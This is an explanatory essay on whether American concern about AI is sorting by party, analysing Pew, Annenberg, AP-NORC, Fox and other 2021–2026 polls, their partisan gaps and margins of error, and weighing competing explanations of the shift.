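# Is concern about AI risk being sorted by political and cultural identity?

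## What it means for an attitude to be sorted by identity

Most Americans are uneasy about artificial intelligence (AI), and Democrats are now more uneasy than Republicans. In September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, the joint polling center of the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults about AI. It found that 64% thought the technology was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

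A difference like that could mean several things. AI may be becoming like climate change, on which an American's party became a good guide to their opinion. It may matter more that over half of both parties gave the same answer. Democrats may be reacting to a Republican president, Donald Trump, who opposes slowing AI down, in which case they would become less concerned under a Democratic one. Or party may be a proxy for something else, such as people's religion, their work or how much they enjoy technology. Choosing among these readings requires a few terms from political science, because the everyday word "polarized" covers several things that can happen separately.

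### Sorting, polarization and the partisan gap

Imagine 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans, of whom 52 worry about AI. If 26 people in each party worry, knowing someone's party doesn't help you guess whether they worry, because the chance is 52% either way. Now suppose 40 of the worriers are Democrats and 12 are Republicans. A poll that reported only the total would show no change, but 80% of Democrats now worry, compared with 24% of Republicans. Someone who guessed that every Democrat worries and no Republican does would be right for 78 of the 100 people (40 worried Democrats and 38 unworried Republicans). With the even split, the best they could do was 52.

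Sorting is this rise in how well group membership predicts an opinion, whether or not opinion in the whole population changes. The group can be a party, a church or an occupation. For parties, the usual measure is the partisan gap, which is the percentage of Democrats giving an answer minus the percentage of Republicans giving it. The gap is negative when the Republican percentage is higher. In the example, it goes from 0 to 56 percentage points. People can produce such a gap by changing their opinion to suit their party or by changing party to suit their opinion, and the totals look the same in both cases.

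Polarization means that opinions move toward opposite extremes. If 100 mildly uneasy people became either terrified or delighted, in the same proportions in both parties, opinion would have polarized without any sorting. The 40/12 split could arise without anyone feeling more strongly than before.

Political scientists have argued for two decades over whether the American public has polarized or only sorted. Morris Fiorina of Stanford University gives the standard definition of polarization as "the middle loses to the extremes", and in *Has the American Public Polarized?* he finds no evidence of it among the public at large. He does find sorting. In a companion essay for the Hoover Institution, he writes that liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats have largely disappeared, so the middle still exists but is unwelcome in either party. Abramowitz (2013), in *What If the Pundits Are Right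 After All?*, had already objected that an earlier statement of this position was far from the consensus, citing several scholars who had documented polarization among ordinary voters. Mason (2015) described the field as unable to agree on whether polarization exists. Part of the difficulty is the evidence, much of which Fiorina and Abrams (2008), in *Political Polarization in the American Public*, judged too weak to support the inferences drawn from it. One can ask whether concern about AI is sorting without taking a side in this debate.

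A real case comes fairly close to the invented one. Pew Research Center, a polling organization, asks Americans each year whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that 52% were more concerned than excited in both 2023 and 2026. Between those years, the share fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans and rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats. The middle group, who felt equally concerned and excited, held nearly steady at 36% and then 37%.

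The partisan gap on Pew's question therefore went from −13 to +7. Taken strictly, party was a *better* guide to a person's answer in 2023 than in 2026; it just pointed the other way. In 2025 it was almost no guide at all, with Republicans at 50% and Democrats at 51%. So concern has sorted by party since 2025, modestly, and over the longer period the parties have changed places. Anyone who cites these figures as the start of something bigger is betting that the lines will keep moving in the directions they have taken since 2023. (Pew counts leaners, the independents who say they lean to a party, with that party. Some pollsters do not, and this alone can shift a gap by some points.)

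### Salience and issue ownership

An opinion can follow party closely without deciding anyone's vote. Sorting is therefore distinct from salience, which is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or name the country's problems. *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026), a guide from an advocacy institute, cites an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 midterm elections in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. That is a high share for an issue so new to campaigns, but it probably overstates the importance of AI itself. The question combined AI with data centers, the large computing sites that run it, and a voter can be angry about a building site or an electricity bill without having a particular view of the technology.

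Issue ownership is a lasting public belief that one party handles an issue better than the other. Neither party owns AI in this sense. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% said that neither could do a good job. About two weeks earlier, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) had reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. These small leads in opposite directions suggest that public opinion isn't settled. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that only about half of each party's supporters told AP-NORC that their own party was better equipped to handle AI.

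Concern about an issue can divide along party lines before voters trust a party to deal with it. Democrats can come to worry more than Republicans about AI risk while doubting that their own politicians would do anything about it, which is roughly the pattern in the September figures.

### The different worries inside "concern about AI"

Polls use "concern about AI" for at least six different things:

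- general unease about where the technology is going;
- fear for jobs, one's own or other people's;
- loss of privacy;
- harm to the environment, mostly from data centers;
- distrust of the companies that build AI or of the officials who regulate it;
- loss-of-control risk, the risk that advanced AI systems escape human control and do very great harm, up to human extinction.

One person can hold several worries about AI at once. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the Associated Press about the AP-NORC poll, named job losses, including his own, as his first concern and then brought up the film *Terminator*. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes a shift among survey researchers from single approval questions toward separate measures of concern about bias, misinformation and the displacement of human decision-making.

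The separation matters because the partisan gap varies so much from one worry to the next. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adults about several of them in June and July 2026. The table, taken from the center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026), shows the share of each party that expected AI to do harm over the next ten years. The last row shows the share that thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

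| Subject | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 41% | 36% | +5 |
| Personal privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | +9 |
| Employment and jobs | 66% | 50% | +16 |
| Environment | 58% | 37% | +21 |
| Too little regulation | 80% | 58% | +22 |

Party seems to matter little if you read only the top row, and a lot if you read only the bottom row. Annenberg did not ask about loss of control. The nearest evidence is AP-NORC's finding that about eight in ten adults think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. That finding is only loosely related to loss of control, because a person can want AI under human control while thinking of chatbots or driverless trucks rather than extinction.

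A partisan gap can appear on one AI worry and not another because some worries involve issues that already divide the parties. Democrats and Republicans disagreed about environmental protection and business regulation long before chatbots, so answers to a question that mentions either subject reflect that disagreement as well as views on AI. Other questions are partly about who is in power. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) shows that the two parties were equally concerned about AI in daily life, yet 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate it effectively, compared with 44% of all adults. Trust in companies is a separate issue. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, with Republicans the most trusting group.

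General questions also let people weigh the good against the bad. In Annenberg's survey of February and March, 57% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans expected AI to help medical research, and a Democrat who fears for jobs may weigh that hope against the fear when asked about the country as a whole. But some general questions still show a wide partisan gap. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI "very serious", a gap of 24 points on a question that mentions no particular harm.

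The overall level of agreement also limits how far the parties can differ. If two parties are of equal size and a share *p* of everyone gives an answer, the gap between the parties cannot exceed twice the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. When 95% agree, the parties can differ by at most 10 points. At 80%, roughly the level of support for human control, they could still differ by 40, so the similarity AP-NORC found there does not follow from the total alone.

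Partisan gaps on some issues may spread to others. Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman (2025), in *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization*, argue that American partisans have moved apart systematically across whole policy domains rather than one issue at a time. If voters come to see AI as a matter of environmental policy or business regulation, their existing loyalties in those domains could carry over to questions about AI on which the parties now agree.

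### Four views and what they predict

The party-sorting view is that AI is becoming one of the issues on which Democrats and Republicans take opposite sides. Its main evidence is the reversal in Pew's figures. If the view is right, the Democratic lead in concern should keep growing over the next few years, spread from the environment and regulation to loss-of-control risk, and outlast a change of president.

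According to the cross-party view, the agreement between the parties matters more than the gap. Most Democrats and most Republicans want more regulation, and researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) concluded from a national survey that AI "is not a polarized issue", though they found that the parties differed on trust in scientists. If this view is right, the parties will stay close on human control and the protection of workers, and neither will become the party associated with the issue.

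Partisans may also be reacting to who governs, which is called a presidential-party effect. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that by February 2026 Democrats doubted the government's ability to regulate AI more than Republicans did. If that is because Trump runs the government, the gap should last while he is in office and shrink or reverse once a Democrat replaces him, and answers to questions about trust in government should change most.

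On the other-identities view, religion, occupation and technology affinity (a tendency to seek out and enjoy using technical systems) predict attitudes toward AI much better than party does. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. That difference is five times the partisan gap on the same question, though some non-users presumably avoid AI because they dislike it. If this view is right, people within each party will continue to disagree about AI, and the partisan gap should shrink considerably when researchers compare Democrats and Republicans with the same religion, line of work and habits of AI use.

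While a Republican is president, the party-sorting view and the who-governs view both predict that Democrats will worry more. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Democrats won the House and the Senate. This did little to separate the two views, because Trump remains president for two more years. A clean test has to wait for a Democratic president, in January 2029 at the earliest. Until then, the most useful survey questions are probably those that mention neither the government nor the companies, because a growing party gap on those questions is harder to attribute to dislike of whoever is in charge.

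The same poll can support both the cross-party view and the party-sorting view. When 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans say that the government has done too little, a majority in each party holds that opinion, but the parties are 22 points apart. Supporters of the two views disagree about whether the Republican figure will still be above half in a few years.

### What agreement within a group is worth

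Whether attitudes are sorted by identity affects how far anyone should trust the opinions of the people around them. Suppose a person who weighs the evidence about some AI risk alone gets the answer right 60% of the time. That person's verdict multiplies the odds in its favor by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Ten people who reach the same verdict independently multiply the odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58. But if nine of them took their opinion from the tenth, such as a politician who publicly signaled where their side stands (an elite cue), all ten together multiply the odds by only 1.5. Real groups fall somewhere in between, and the more closely belief follows group, the nearer they come to the lower figure. People may also judge evidence in ways that protect their standing in a group, which researchers call identity-protective cognition. When they do, even the opinions of members who have read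 a great deal are not independent evidence.

In the earlier example of 100 people with a 40/12 split, 80% of Democrats worry and 76% of Republicans do not. Members of each party could take comfort from near-agreement among the people they know, even though the two majority views cannot both be right.

Concern about AI risk may be correct even if it spread through party loyalty. A skeptic who dismisses loss-of-control risk because Democrats believe in it makes the same mistake as a Democrat who accepts it for that reason. Agreement between people with different loyalties is stronger evidence, and so is the opinion of people who break with their own side when doing so harms them. Agreement within an occupation is harder to judge because its members share knowledge as well as an identity. Truck drivers who agree that AI will struggle on icy roads may have copied one another or may want it to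 be true, but their agreement may also reflect their experience of driving on ice.

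## The view that concern about AI is being sorted by party

The case for the party-sorting view rests on a three-year trend in the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Pollsters who use different questions and different ways of finding respondents report that the gap has moved in the same direction, which is much harder to explain away than a gap of a few points in one poll.

### Pew's yearly series

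Pew Research Center (2026) has the longest record. The table shows the share of each group that felt more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life.

| Poll | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% | −14 |
| December 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% | −14 |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% | −13 |
| August 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% | −9 |
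| June 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% | +1 |
| June 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% | +7 |

The first row is not strictly comparable with the rest, since the 2021 version explained what AI programs do before asking about "artificial intelligence computer programs" (Pew Research Center, 2026, questionnaire). This difference matters little, because the 2022 figures for the two parties are identical.

Concern rose by 14 points nationally between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, the first months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats, so the gap between the parties barely changed. Opinion has sorted by party only since then. The national figure has stayed within two points of 52%, while the gap has swung by 20 points.

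Each party accounted for half of the 20-point swing, with Democrats up 10 and Republicans down 10. Republicans had fallen nine points by June 2025 and fell one more in the following year. Democrats were flat until August 2024, then rose five points in each of the next two readings. The largest shift in the gap between two consecutive polls, 10 points, came between August 2024 and June 2025, when Trump returned to the White House. A presidential-party effect would also produce that timing, which complicates the party-sorting view. However, the first four points of the Republican decline came while Joe Biden was president.

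Republicans have moved from concern about AI toward ambivalence rather than enthusiasm. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Republicans who felt equally concerned and excited rose from 31% to 40%, while the share who were more excited than concerned rose from 9% to 10%. There are still about five mostly concerned Republicans for every mostly excited one. Among Democrats, the share who felt equally concerned and excited fell from 40% to 34%, and the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 12% to 9%.

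### Who moved

Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Pew found no significant change among moderate and conservative Democrats or among moderate and liberal Republicans.

Liberal Democrats were therefore no more worried than their party as a whole in 2023 (45% against 46%). If they make up about half of the party, roughly 49% of the other half must now be worried for the total to be 56%. The gap between the two halves would then be about 14 points, compared with almost none in 2023.

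A supporter of the party-sorting view would say that liberals and conservatives moved first because people with strong ideological views tend to follow politics closely and hear sooner where their side stands. Moderates would then catch up later. But liberals and conservatives may have reacted to something moderates care less about, such as the wealth and political connections of the technology industry, in which case moderates may never follow. Pew's next one or two yearly polls should help show which explanation is right. If moderate Democrats are still near 50% in 2028, the first explanation will look weak.

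People switching parties might account for a point or two of the change in each party's concern since 2023, but the rest is probably people changing their minds. Suppose the parties are equal in size and nobody's feelings about AI changed after 2023. For switching alone to lower Republican concern from 59% to 49% and raise Democratic concern from 46% to 56%, a tenth of all Republicans, every one of them mostly concerned about AI, would have had to become Democrats. An equal number of Democrats, none of them mostly concerned, would have had to become Republicans. That isn't believable, because very few people choose a party by their feelings about AI.

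The partisan gap also reversed on Pew's question about jobs, though less symmetrically. In 2024 and 2026, Pew asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. The share of Democrats who expected fewer jobs rose from 58% to 75%, while the Republican share fell from 70% to 68%. The Democratic share was 12 points below the Republican share in 2024 and 7 points above it in 2026. The rise among Democrats accounts for 17 points of that 19-point change.

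This is weaker evidence of sorting than the main series. Republicans already expected job losses in 2024, so most of the rise among Democrats only brought them level with Republicans. That pattern could appear without party loyalty if people in both parties read the same alarming news about employment. Only the last 7 points of the rise look like sorting, because Democrats moved past Republicans and Republicans did not follow.

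### Whether the 7-point gap could be chance

A poll can show a gap between two groups that agree, because of chance in who answers. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives the margins of error for checking this. In the June 2026 survey, they were 2.8 points for the 1,513 Republicans and 2.6 points for the 1,826 Democrats, both at the 95% confidence level.

For a simple random sample of *n* people who are evenly divided on a question, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), or 2.5 points for the Republicans and 2.3 for the Democrats. Pew's margins are larger because it counts some respondents more heavily than others to make the sample match the population, and this uneven weighting reduces precision. The design effect is the square of the ratio of Pew's margin to the simple random sample's margin, about 1.2 for Republicans and 1.3 for Democrats. The 1,513 Republicans therefore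 give about as much precision as a simple random sample of 1,200, and the 1,826 Democrats about as much as one of 1,400.

The 7-point gap is distinguishable from zero. Because the two groups are separate samples, their margins of error combine as √(2.8² + 2.6²), or 3.8 points, so the gap could be anywhere from about 3 to about 11 points. The standard error is 3.8/1.96, or 1.95 points, which puts the gap 3.6 standard errors from zero. If the parties really agreed, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 3,000 polls. Pew rounds its percentages, so the gap before rounding could be as small as 6 points, which is still 3.1 standard errors from zero.

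Whether the gap *grew* in the past year is less clear. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 adults for its 2025 reading. If the parties made up the same shares of that sample and weighting reduced precision by the same amount, the margin on the 2025 gap was about 3.2 points, so that year's +1 is compatible with no gap. The rise from +1 to +7 is 6 points, with a margin of √(3.8² + 3.2²), or 5.0. The rise is only slightly larger than its margin, and rounding could account for the difference. The 20-point swing since 2023 is well outside its margin, which would be only about 5.4 points even if the 2023 poll had been no larger than the 2026 one.

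All of this covers only errors due to chance. Pew's cumulative response rate, which accounts for refusals and dropouts at every stage, is 3%. Pew weights its sample by party, 2024 vote, religious affiliation and frequency of internet use, among other things, which rules out the crudest distortions. But people who join a survey panel may still feel differently about technology than people who don't. That would probably affect the measured level of concern more than the trend, as long as similar kinds of people refuse every year.

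### Other polls that moved the same way

The closest match to Pew's reversal comes from medicine. *Trends in perception of generative AI in healthcare by US adult demographics* (Rader, Gertz and colleagues, 2026) compares a survey of 3,130 adults in May 2023 with one of 3,088 adults in November 2025. Both surveys asked whether AI was better than clinicians at diagnosis and at avoiding bias, and whether people would be comfortable with primary care or therapy led by AI. The table shows how the share giving the favorable answer changed, in percentage points.

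| Favorable answer | Democrats | Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is better at diagnosis | −0.1 | +10.3 | 10.4 |
| AI is better at avoiding bias | −10.1 | +7.1 | 17.2 |
| Comfortable with AI-led primary care | −9.0 | +5.3 | 14.3 |
| Comfortable with AI-led therapy | −5.4 | +4.8 | 10.2 |

As in Pew's series, most of this divergence did not show in the national totals. Comfort with AI-led primary care fell by only 1.0 point overall, and comfort with AI-led therapy by 0.7. Between 2023 and 2025, Republicans replaced Democrats as the more favorable party. The researchers also checked whether the divergence was really between urban and rural residents, but it did not shrink when they adjusted for where people lived.

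These results support the party-sorting view more than their subject might suggest. The questions are about a doctor's office and mention neither the government nor technology companies, so dislike of either is a less obvious explanation. The sample is a weakness, because Rader and colleagues recruited people who had just finished an unrelated questionnaire on SurveyMonkey, which doesn't produce a random sample, although they recruited the same way both times. Rader and colleagues suggest that the divide could become a fixed marker of identity, as happened with vaccination. Two surveys can't show that this is happening, and comfort with an AI therapist is quite different from worry about AI risk.

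Opinions of AI companies have also become more divided by party. The Axios Harris Poll 100 is a yearly ranking of company reputations by the news outlet Axios and the pollster Harris. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for the chipmaker Nvidia and for Meta, X and TikTok. John Gerzema, the head of Harris, said that AI firms had "all shifted to the right" except Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, whose scores in the two parties differ by one point.

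According to Axios (2026), each respondent rates three companies, which leaves about 325 raters per company. If 140 of them belong to each party and individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on the party difference is about 4.7 points. On those assumptions, OpenAI's 12-point party difference is real, and so is its increase since 2024, but Anthropic's 1-point difference could easily be 5. Harris also changed its scoring formula in 2026, dropping attributes such as growth and innovation and adding "relevance". Harris says that overall company scores differ by only 0.1 points on average from those under the old formula. That average doesn't rule out a larger effect on the party difference for any one company, since Democrats and Republicans may weigh innovation differently.

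Anthropic is an exception, but it has no earlier ratings for comparison because it first entered the ranking in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). Earlier that year, it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If Democrats had simply turned against AI, they should have marked Anthropic down along with the other companies. They may instead be rating companies partly by their relations with Trump, which is partisan but different from believing that AI is dangerous.

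The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026) also reports that 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year. The difference fits the trend, but 35% is a large share for a party said to be turning against AI.

Age can account for only a small part of the difference between the parties in the Harris poll. Axios suggests that it may explain part of the shift, since younger voters lean Democratic and worry about entry-level jobs. In the poll, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their careers and wages, a difference of 8 points. The share who expected such harm to people like themselves was 42% in Generation Z, 33% among millennials, 39% in Generation X and 37% among baby boomers. Even if every Democrat belonged to Generation Z and every Republican were a baby boomer, age alone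 would produce a gap of only 5 points, and the real parties are far more mixed than that.

Fox News polls give weaker evidence of the same trend. In December 2025, 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. Worry rose 13 points among liberals, 11 among independents and 10 among Democrats. If Democrats and Republicans each make up about 42% of voters, the overall 7-point rise implies an increase of only 2 or 3 points among Republicans. By March 2026, the national figure was 66%, and Democrats and liberals were again among the groups with the largest increases since 2023.

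Fox interviewed only about 1,000 voters each time, including about 420 from each party. At that sample size, the difference between the two parties' changes has a margin of error of nearly 10 points, which is larger than the difference itself. The Fox figures are consistent with sorting but are not enough on their own to establish it.

Fox describes the increase in worry as being across the board, whereas Pew shows Republican concern falling by 10 points. This is probably because Fox asks how worried people are, while Pew asks whether concern outweighs excitement. A Republican who has become slightly more worried about AI but much more excited about it would add to the rise in Fox's poll and could add to the fall in Pew's. If many Republicans have changed in this way, the parties are drawing apart mainly over the benefits of AI, and Republicans still see its dangers.

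### A study of beliefs about AI and work

In July 2026 the psychology news site PsyPost published *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, which seemed to support the party-sorting view directly. Dolan (2026) reported that beliefs about the economic effects of AI already line up with party. The article covered "Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI", a study by Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues in *Public Opinion Quarterly*.

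The preprint *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* reports a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians. The researchers asked them how AI would affect things like prices, product quality and hiring, and whether it would complement or replace workers. They then applied latent class analysis, which assumes that the population contains a few hidden types of people, each with its own probability of giving each answer. The method estimates what the types are and how likely each respondent is to belong to each one.

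*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) identifies four types of people by their views on AI: Complementers, who think it will enhance what workers can do; Substituters, who think it will replace workers; Skeptics, who doubt its promised effects; and Uncertains. A person's type predicted which policies they supported. Substituters favored restrictive measures such as automation taxes, immigration limits and heavy regulation of AI, while Complementers preferred to help workers adapt, for instance through retraining. The types also predicted vote choice, and the preprint concludes that politicians could easily exploit the divisions.

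But the survey dates from November 2023, and its party split ran the other way. Magistro, Borwein and colleagues (2024) reported in *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* that in the United States the Substituters leaned Republican and the Complementers leaned Democratic. An experiment in the same survey, published as *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, found that Democrats were generally optimistic about AI even when it displaced workers, while Republicans became more skeptical when it threatened jobs. By June 2026, Pew found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect job losses. The surveys asked different questions, so they don't show that the parties switched positions, but a reader who took the PsyPost article as a description of 2026 would probably get the parties backwards.

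A single survey cannot show change, and Dolan describes the results as a snapshot. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*, a summary of a grant to Magistro, states that no existing dataset follows these beliefs over time. The grant will pay for four surveys of 2,000 people each over 18 months, which would let her see whether Substituters are moving from one party to the other.

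The study still helps the party-sorting view by suggesting how sorting could work. People's ideas about who wins and who loses from AI predict the policies they want, so a party that adopts those policies will find voters who already support them. But the belief that AI replaces workers does not seem naturally tied to either party. In 2023 it was associated with voting Republican, and it is now slightly more common among Democrats.

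### A gap that has just changed sign

The party-sorting view is right only if the gap between the parties lasts, but the present gap is very new. Pew has published six readings of its main question, and Democrats are ahead by more than chance could explain in only one.

The gap is also still small. If the parties are of equal size, someone who guessed in June 2026 that every Democrat was mostly concerned and no Republican was would be right about 53.5% of the time. Someone who gave the same answer for everyone would be right 52.5% of the time, so knowing a person's party improved accuracy by one percentage point. In 2023, when the best guess was that Republicans were concerned and Democrats were not, knowing the party improved accuracy by four points.

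In August 2023, the partisan gap in concern about AI looked more settled than today's does, yet it disappeared within two years. Three polls over 21 months had found Republicans more concerned than Democrats, by 14, 14 and 13 points, and the gap had persisted through the release of ChatGPT and a 14-point rise in national concern. An analyst applying the trend argument then would have wrongly concluded that worry about AI was becoming a Republican attitude.

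A supporter of the party-sorting view can answer that the old gap was easily changed because AI was not yet much of a campaign issue. The new gap has formed while candidates argue about data centers, regulation and jobs, and it is widest between the liberals and conservatives who care most about those arguments. This answer is reasonable and may turn out to be right, but it is a prediction about how voters will respond to campaigns, and the trend data can't confirm it yet. The wider gaps that AP-NORC (as the Los Angeles Times reported) and YouGov found in September 2026 don't extend Pew's series, because they come from different questions.

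The size of the gap now depends largely on Democrats, since Republican concern hardly changed in the last year. If the share of Republicans who are mostly concerned about AI stays at about 49% and the Democratic share keeps rising by five points a year, the gap will reach 12 points in June 2027 and 22 in June 2029. If the Democratic share levels off too, the gap will stay at about 7 points, with roughly half of each party mostly concerned.

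## The view that concern about AI still crosses party lines

The cross-party view rests mainly on two claims. Roughly half of each party was mostly concerned about AI in Pew's latest poll, and neither party has won voters' trust on the issue, which leaves partisans without an obvious side to take. Both claims describe the present, so someone could accept them and still expect sorting later.

### Levels of concern in the two parties

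In its summer survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center repeated several questions it had asked 1,330 adults in February and March 2026. Of those adults, 1,241 took part both times, so differences between the two surveys mostly reflect people changing their answers. The table gives the results by party from the August edition of the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Answer | Democrats, spring | Republicans, spring | Gap, spring | Democrats, summer | Republicans, summer | Gap, summer |
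|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will harm the country | 45% | 38% | +7 | 41% | 36% | +5 |
| Too little regulation | 77% | 53% | +24 | 80% | 58% | +22 |
| Oppose data centers nearby | 57% | 39% | +18 | 69% | 54% | +15 |

The partisan gap did not grow on any of these questions. The change on data centers best supports the cross-party view. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that national opposition rose 12 points, the largest shift on any AI question in the two surveys. Both parties moved in the same direction on a heated new controversy, and Republicans moved slightly more than Democrats, even though their own president wants AI built quickly. The controversy may have had little to do with AI itself, since people who use AI heavily were almost as opposed to a nearby data center (60%) as people who never use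 it (64%).

These surveys could still have missed slow sorting. Each wave included roughly 650 Democrats and 510 Republicans, so the regulation gap has a margin of error of about 7 points after allowing for Annenberg's weighting. The margin on the *change* in that gap would be about 10 points if the two samples were separate, but it is perhaps 6 because most of the same people took part in both. Pew's gap grew by 6 points in a year, or about 2 points every four months, and Annenberg would not have detected sorting at that pace.

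Comparing Annenberg's two publications directly is misleading because the August edition reclassified the spring respondents by party. In the May edition of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 47% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans expected AI to harm the country, a gap of 12 points. The reclassification cut that spring gap to 7 points, though no one's answer had changed, so comparing the original 12 points with the summer gap of 5 exaggerates the convergence.

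Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) at the University of Wisconsin–Madison found the parties even closer. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, they asked 2,519 adults how risky AI would be for society. Among Republicans, 84.2% said it would be at least "somewhat risky", as did 85.2% of Democrats and 86.8% of independents. Answers differed more by age than by party. Among people aged 18 to 25, 57% chose one of the two strongest answers, compared with 44% of those 65 and over. The university funded the work with money from the John Templeton Foundation, the Morgridge Institute for Research and its own alumni research foundation.

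The parties were also level on benefits. The report's detailed results add up to 75.6% of Republicans and 75.5% of Democrats who see AI as at least somewhat beneficial. Its summary gives 84.2% for Republicans, but this is probably a copying error, because it is identical to the Republican figure for risk.

The Wisconsin report came out in June 2026, but its interviews took place between October 7 and 16, 2025, only four months after Pew found the parties level and eight months before Pew found Democrats ahead. The Wisconsin result therefore fits Pew's series quite well, and it isn't evidence that the parties were still level in June 2026.

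### Whether either party owns the issue

From February 27 to March 3, interviewers in a poll for NBC News (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters which party would do a better job on each of several issues. Voters could also say that the parties were about the same or that neither would do a good job. The table compares AI with three older issues.

| Issue | Democrats better | Republicans better | About the same | Neither |
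|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border security | 26% | 53% | 8% | 13% |
| Health care | 48% | 28% | 7% | 17% |
| The economy | 40% | 40% | 7% | 12% |
| Artificial intelligence | 19% | 20% | 24% | 33% |

The parties tied on both AI and the economy, but 80% of voters trusted one party or the other on the economy, and only 39% did on AI. In *Poll: Majority of voters say risks of AI outweigh the benefits*, Smith (2026) reported that each party scored lower on AI than on any other issue in the survey. Bill McInturff, a Republican whose firm helped run the poll, told NBC that the issue was "up for grabs". In July, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center that they agreed with neither party's AI policies.

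Voters seem to fall back on party loyalty when a pollster makes it harder to avoid choosing. In April, Fox News found that 51% thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46% thought Republicans would, while only 3% gave any other answer. Among Republicans, 84% picked their own party. It's unlikely that so many Republicans had a considered view of their party's AI policy when so few voters in the NBC poll trusted either side.

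Polls disagree about which party the public trusts more on AI. On September 22, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a "significant advantage" for Democrats, which is some evidence that they are taking over the issue. But a week earlier, Rothschild had reported a small Republican lead in a different poll. Public trust probably did not swing that far in a week, and a party that owned the issue would lead on it regardless of the pollster.

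The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than Trump on eight issues. On regulating AI, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said better, a gap of 65 points. The gap was larger, at 76 points, on both immigration and inflation. The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* also reports that 22% of each party thought Harris would have handled AI about the same as Trump, compared with only 7% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans on immigration.

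Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, found this lack of polarization striking when Americans are divided over almost everything else. He thinks voters in both parties are worried and have not yet seen what positions their politicians will settle on, so either party could gain by persuading them that it has the right approach.

The comparison gives him only limited support. A 65-point gap is very large, and the question names two rival candidates, so it largely measures whom people voted for. AI also had the smallest gap of the eight issues by only one point. On lowering the cost of prescription drugs, 75% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans thought Harris would have done better, a gap of 66 points. Drug prices have been a campaign issue for decades, so a gap of that size doesn't show that an issue is too new to have party lines.

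Annenberg's repeat interviews give better support to Levendusky's picture of an undecided public. People's answers about AI's effect on the country correlated at 0.64 between the two waves, where 1 would mean that everyone had kept the same position relative to everyone else. Some of the shortfall is ordinary survey noise, but many people evidently have weakly held opinions. These people could also quickly adopt their party's position once its leaders took a clear one. The fact that neither party owns the issue is therefore stronger evidence against sorting now than against sorting later.

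### Disagreement among Republicans

Politico's *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* reported in May 2026 that most of Trump's voters did not share his wish to deregulate AI, which suggests that AI was not yet a party issue. Only 13% of people who had voted for Trump in 2024 wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI. About three-quarters wanted it either to impose strict rules or to set broad principles for companies to work out. The combined figure overstates support for tough regulation, because the second option would require rather little of companies. Trump's voters were also evenly divided over whether the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, at 42% each way.

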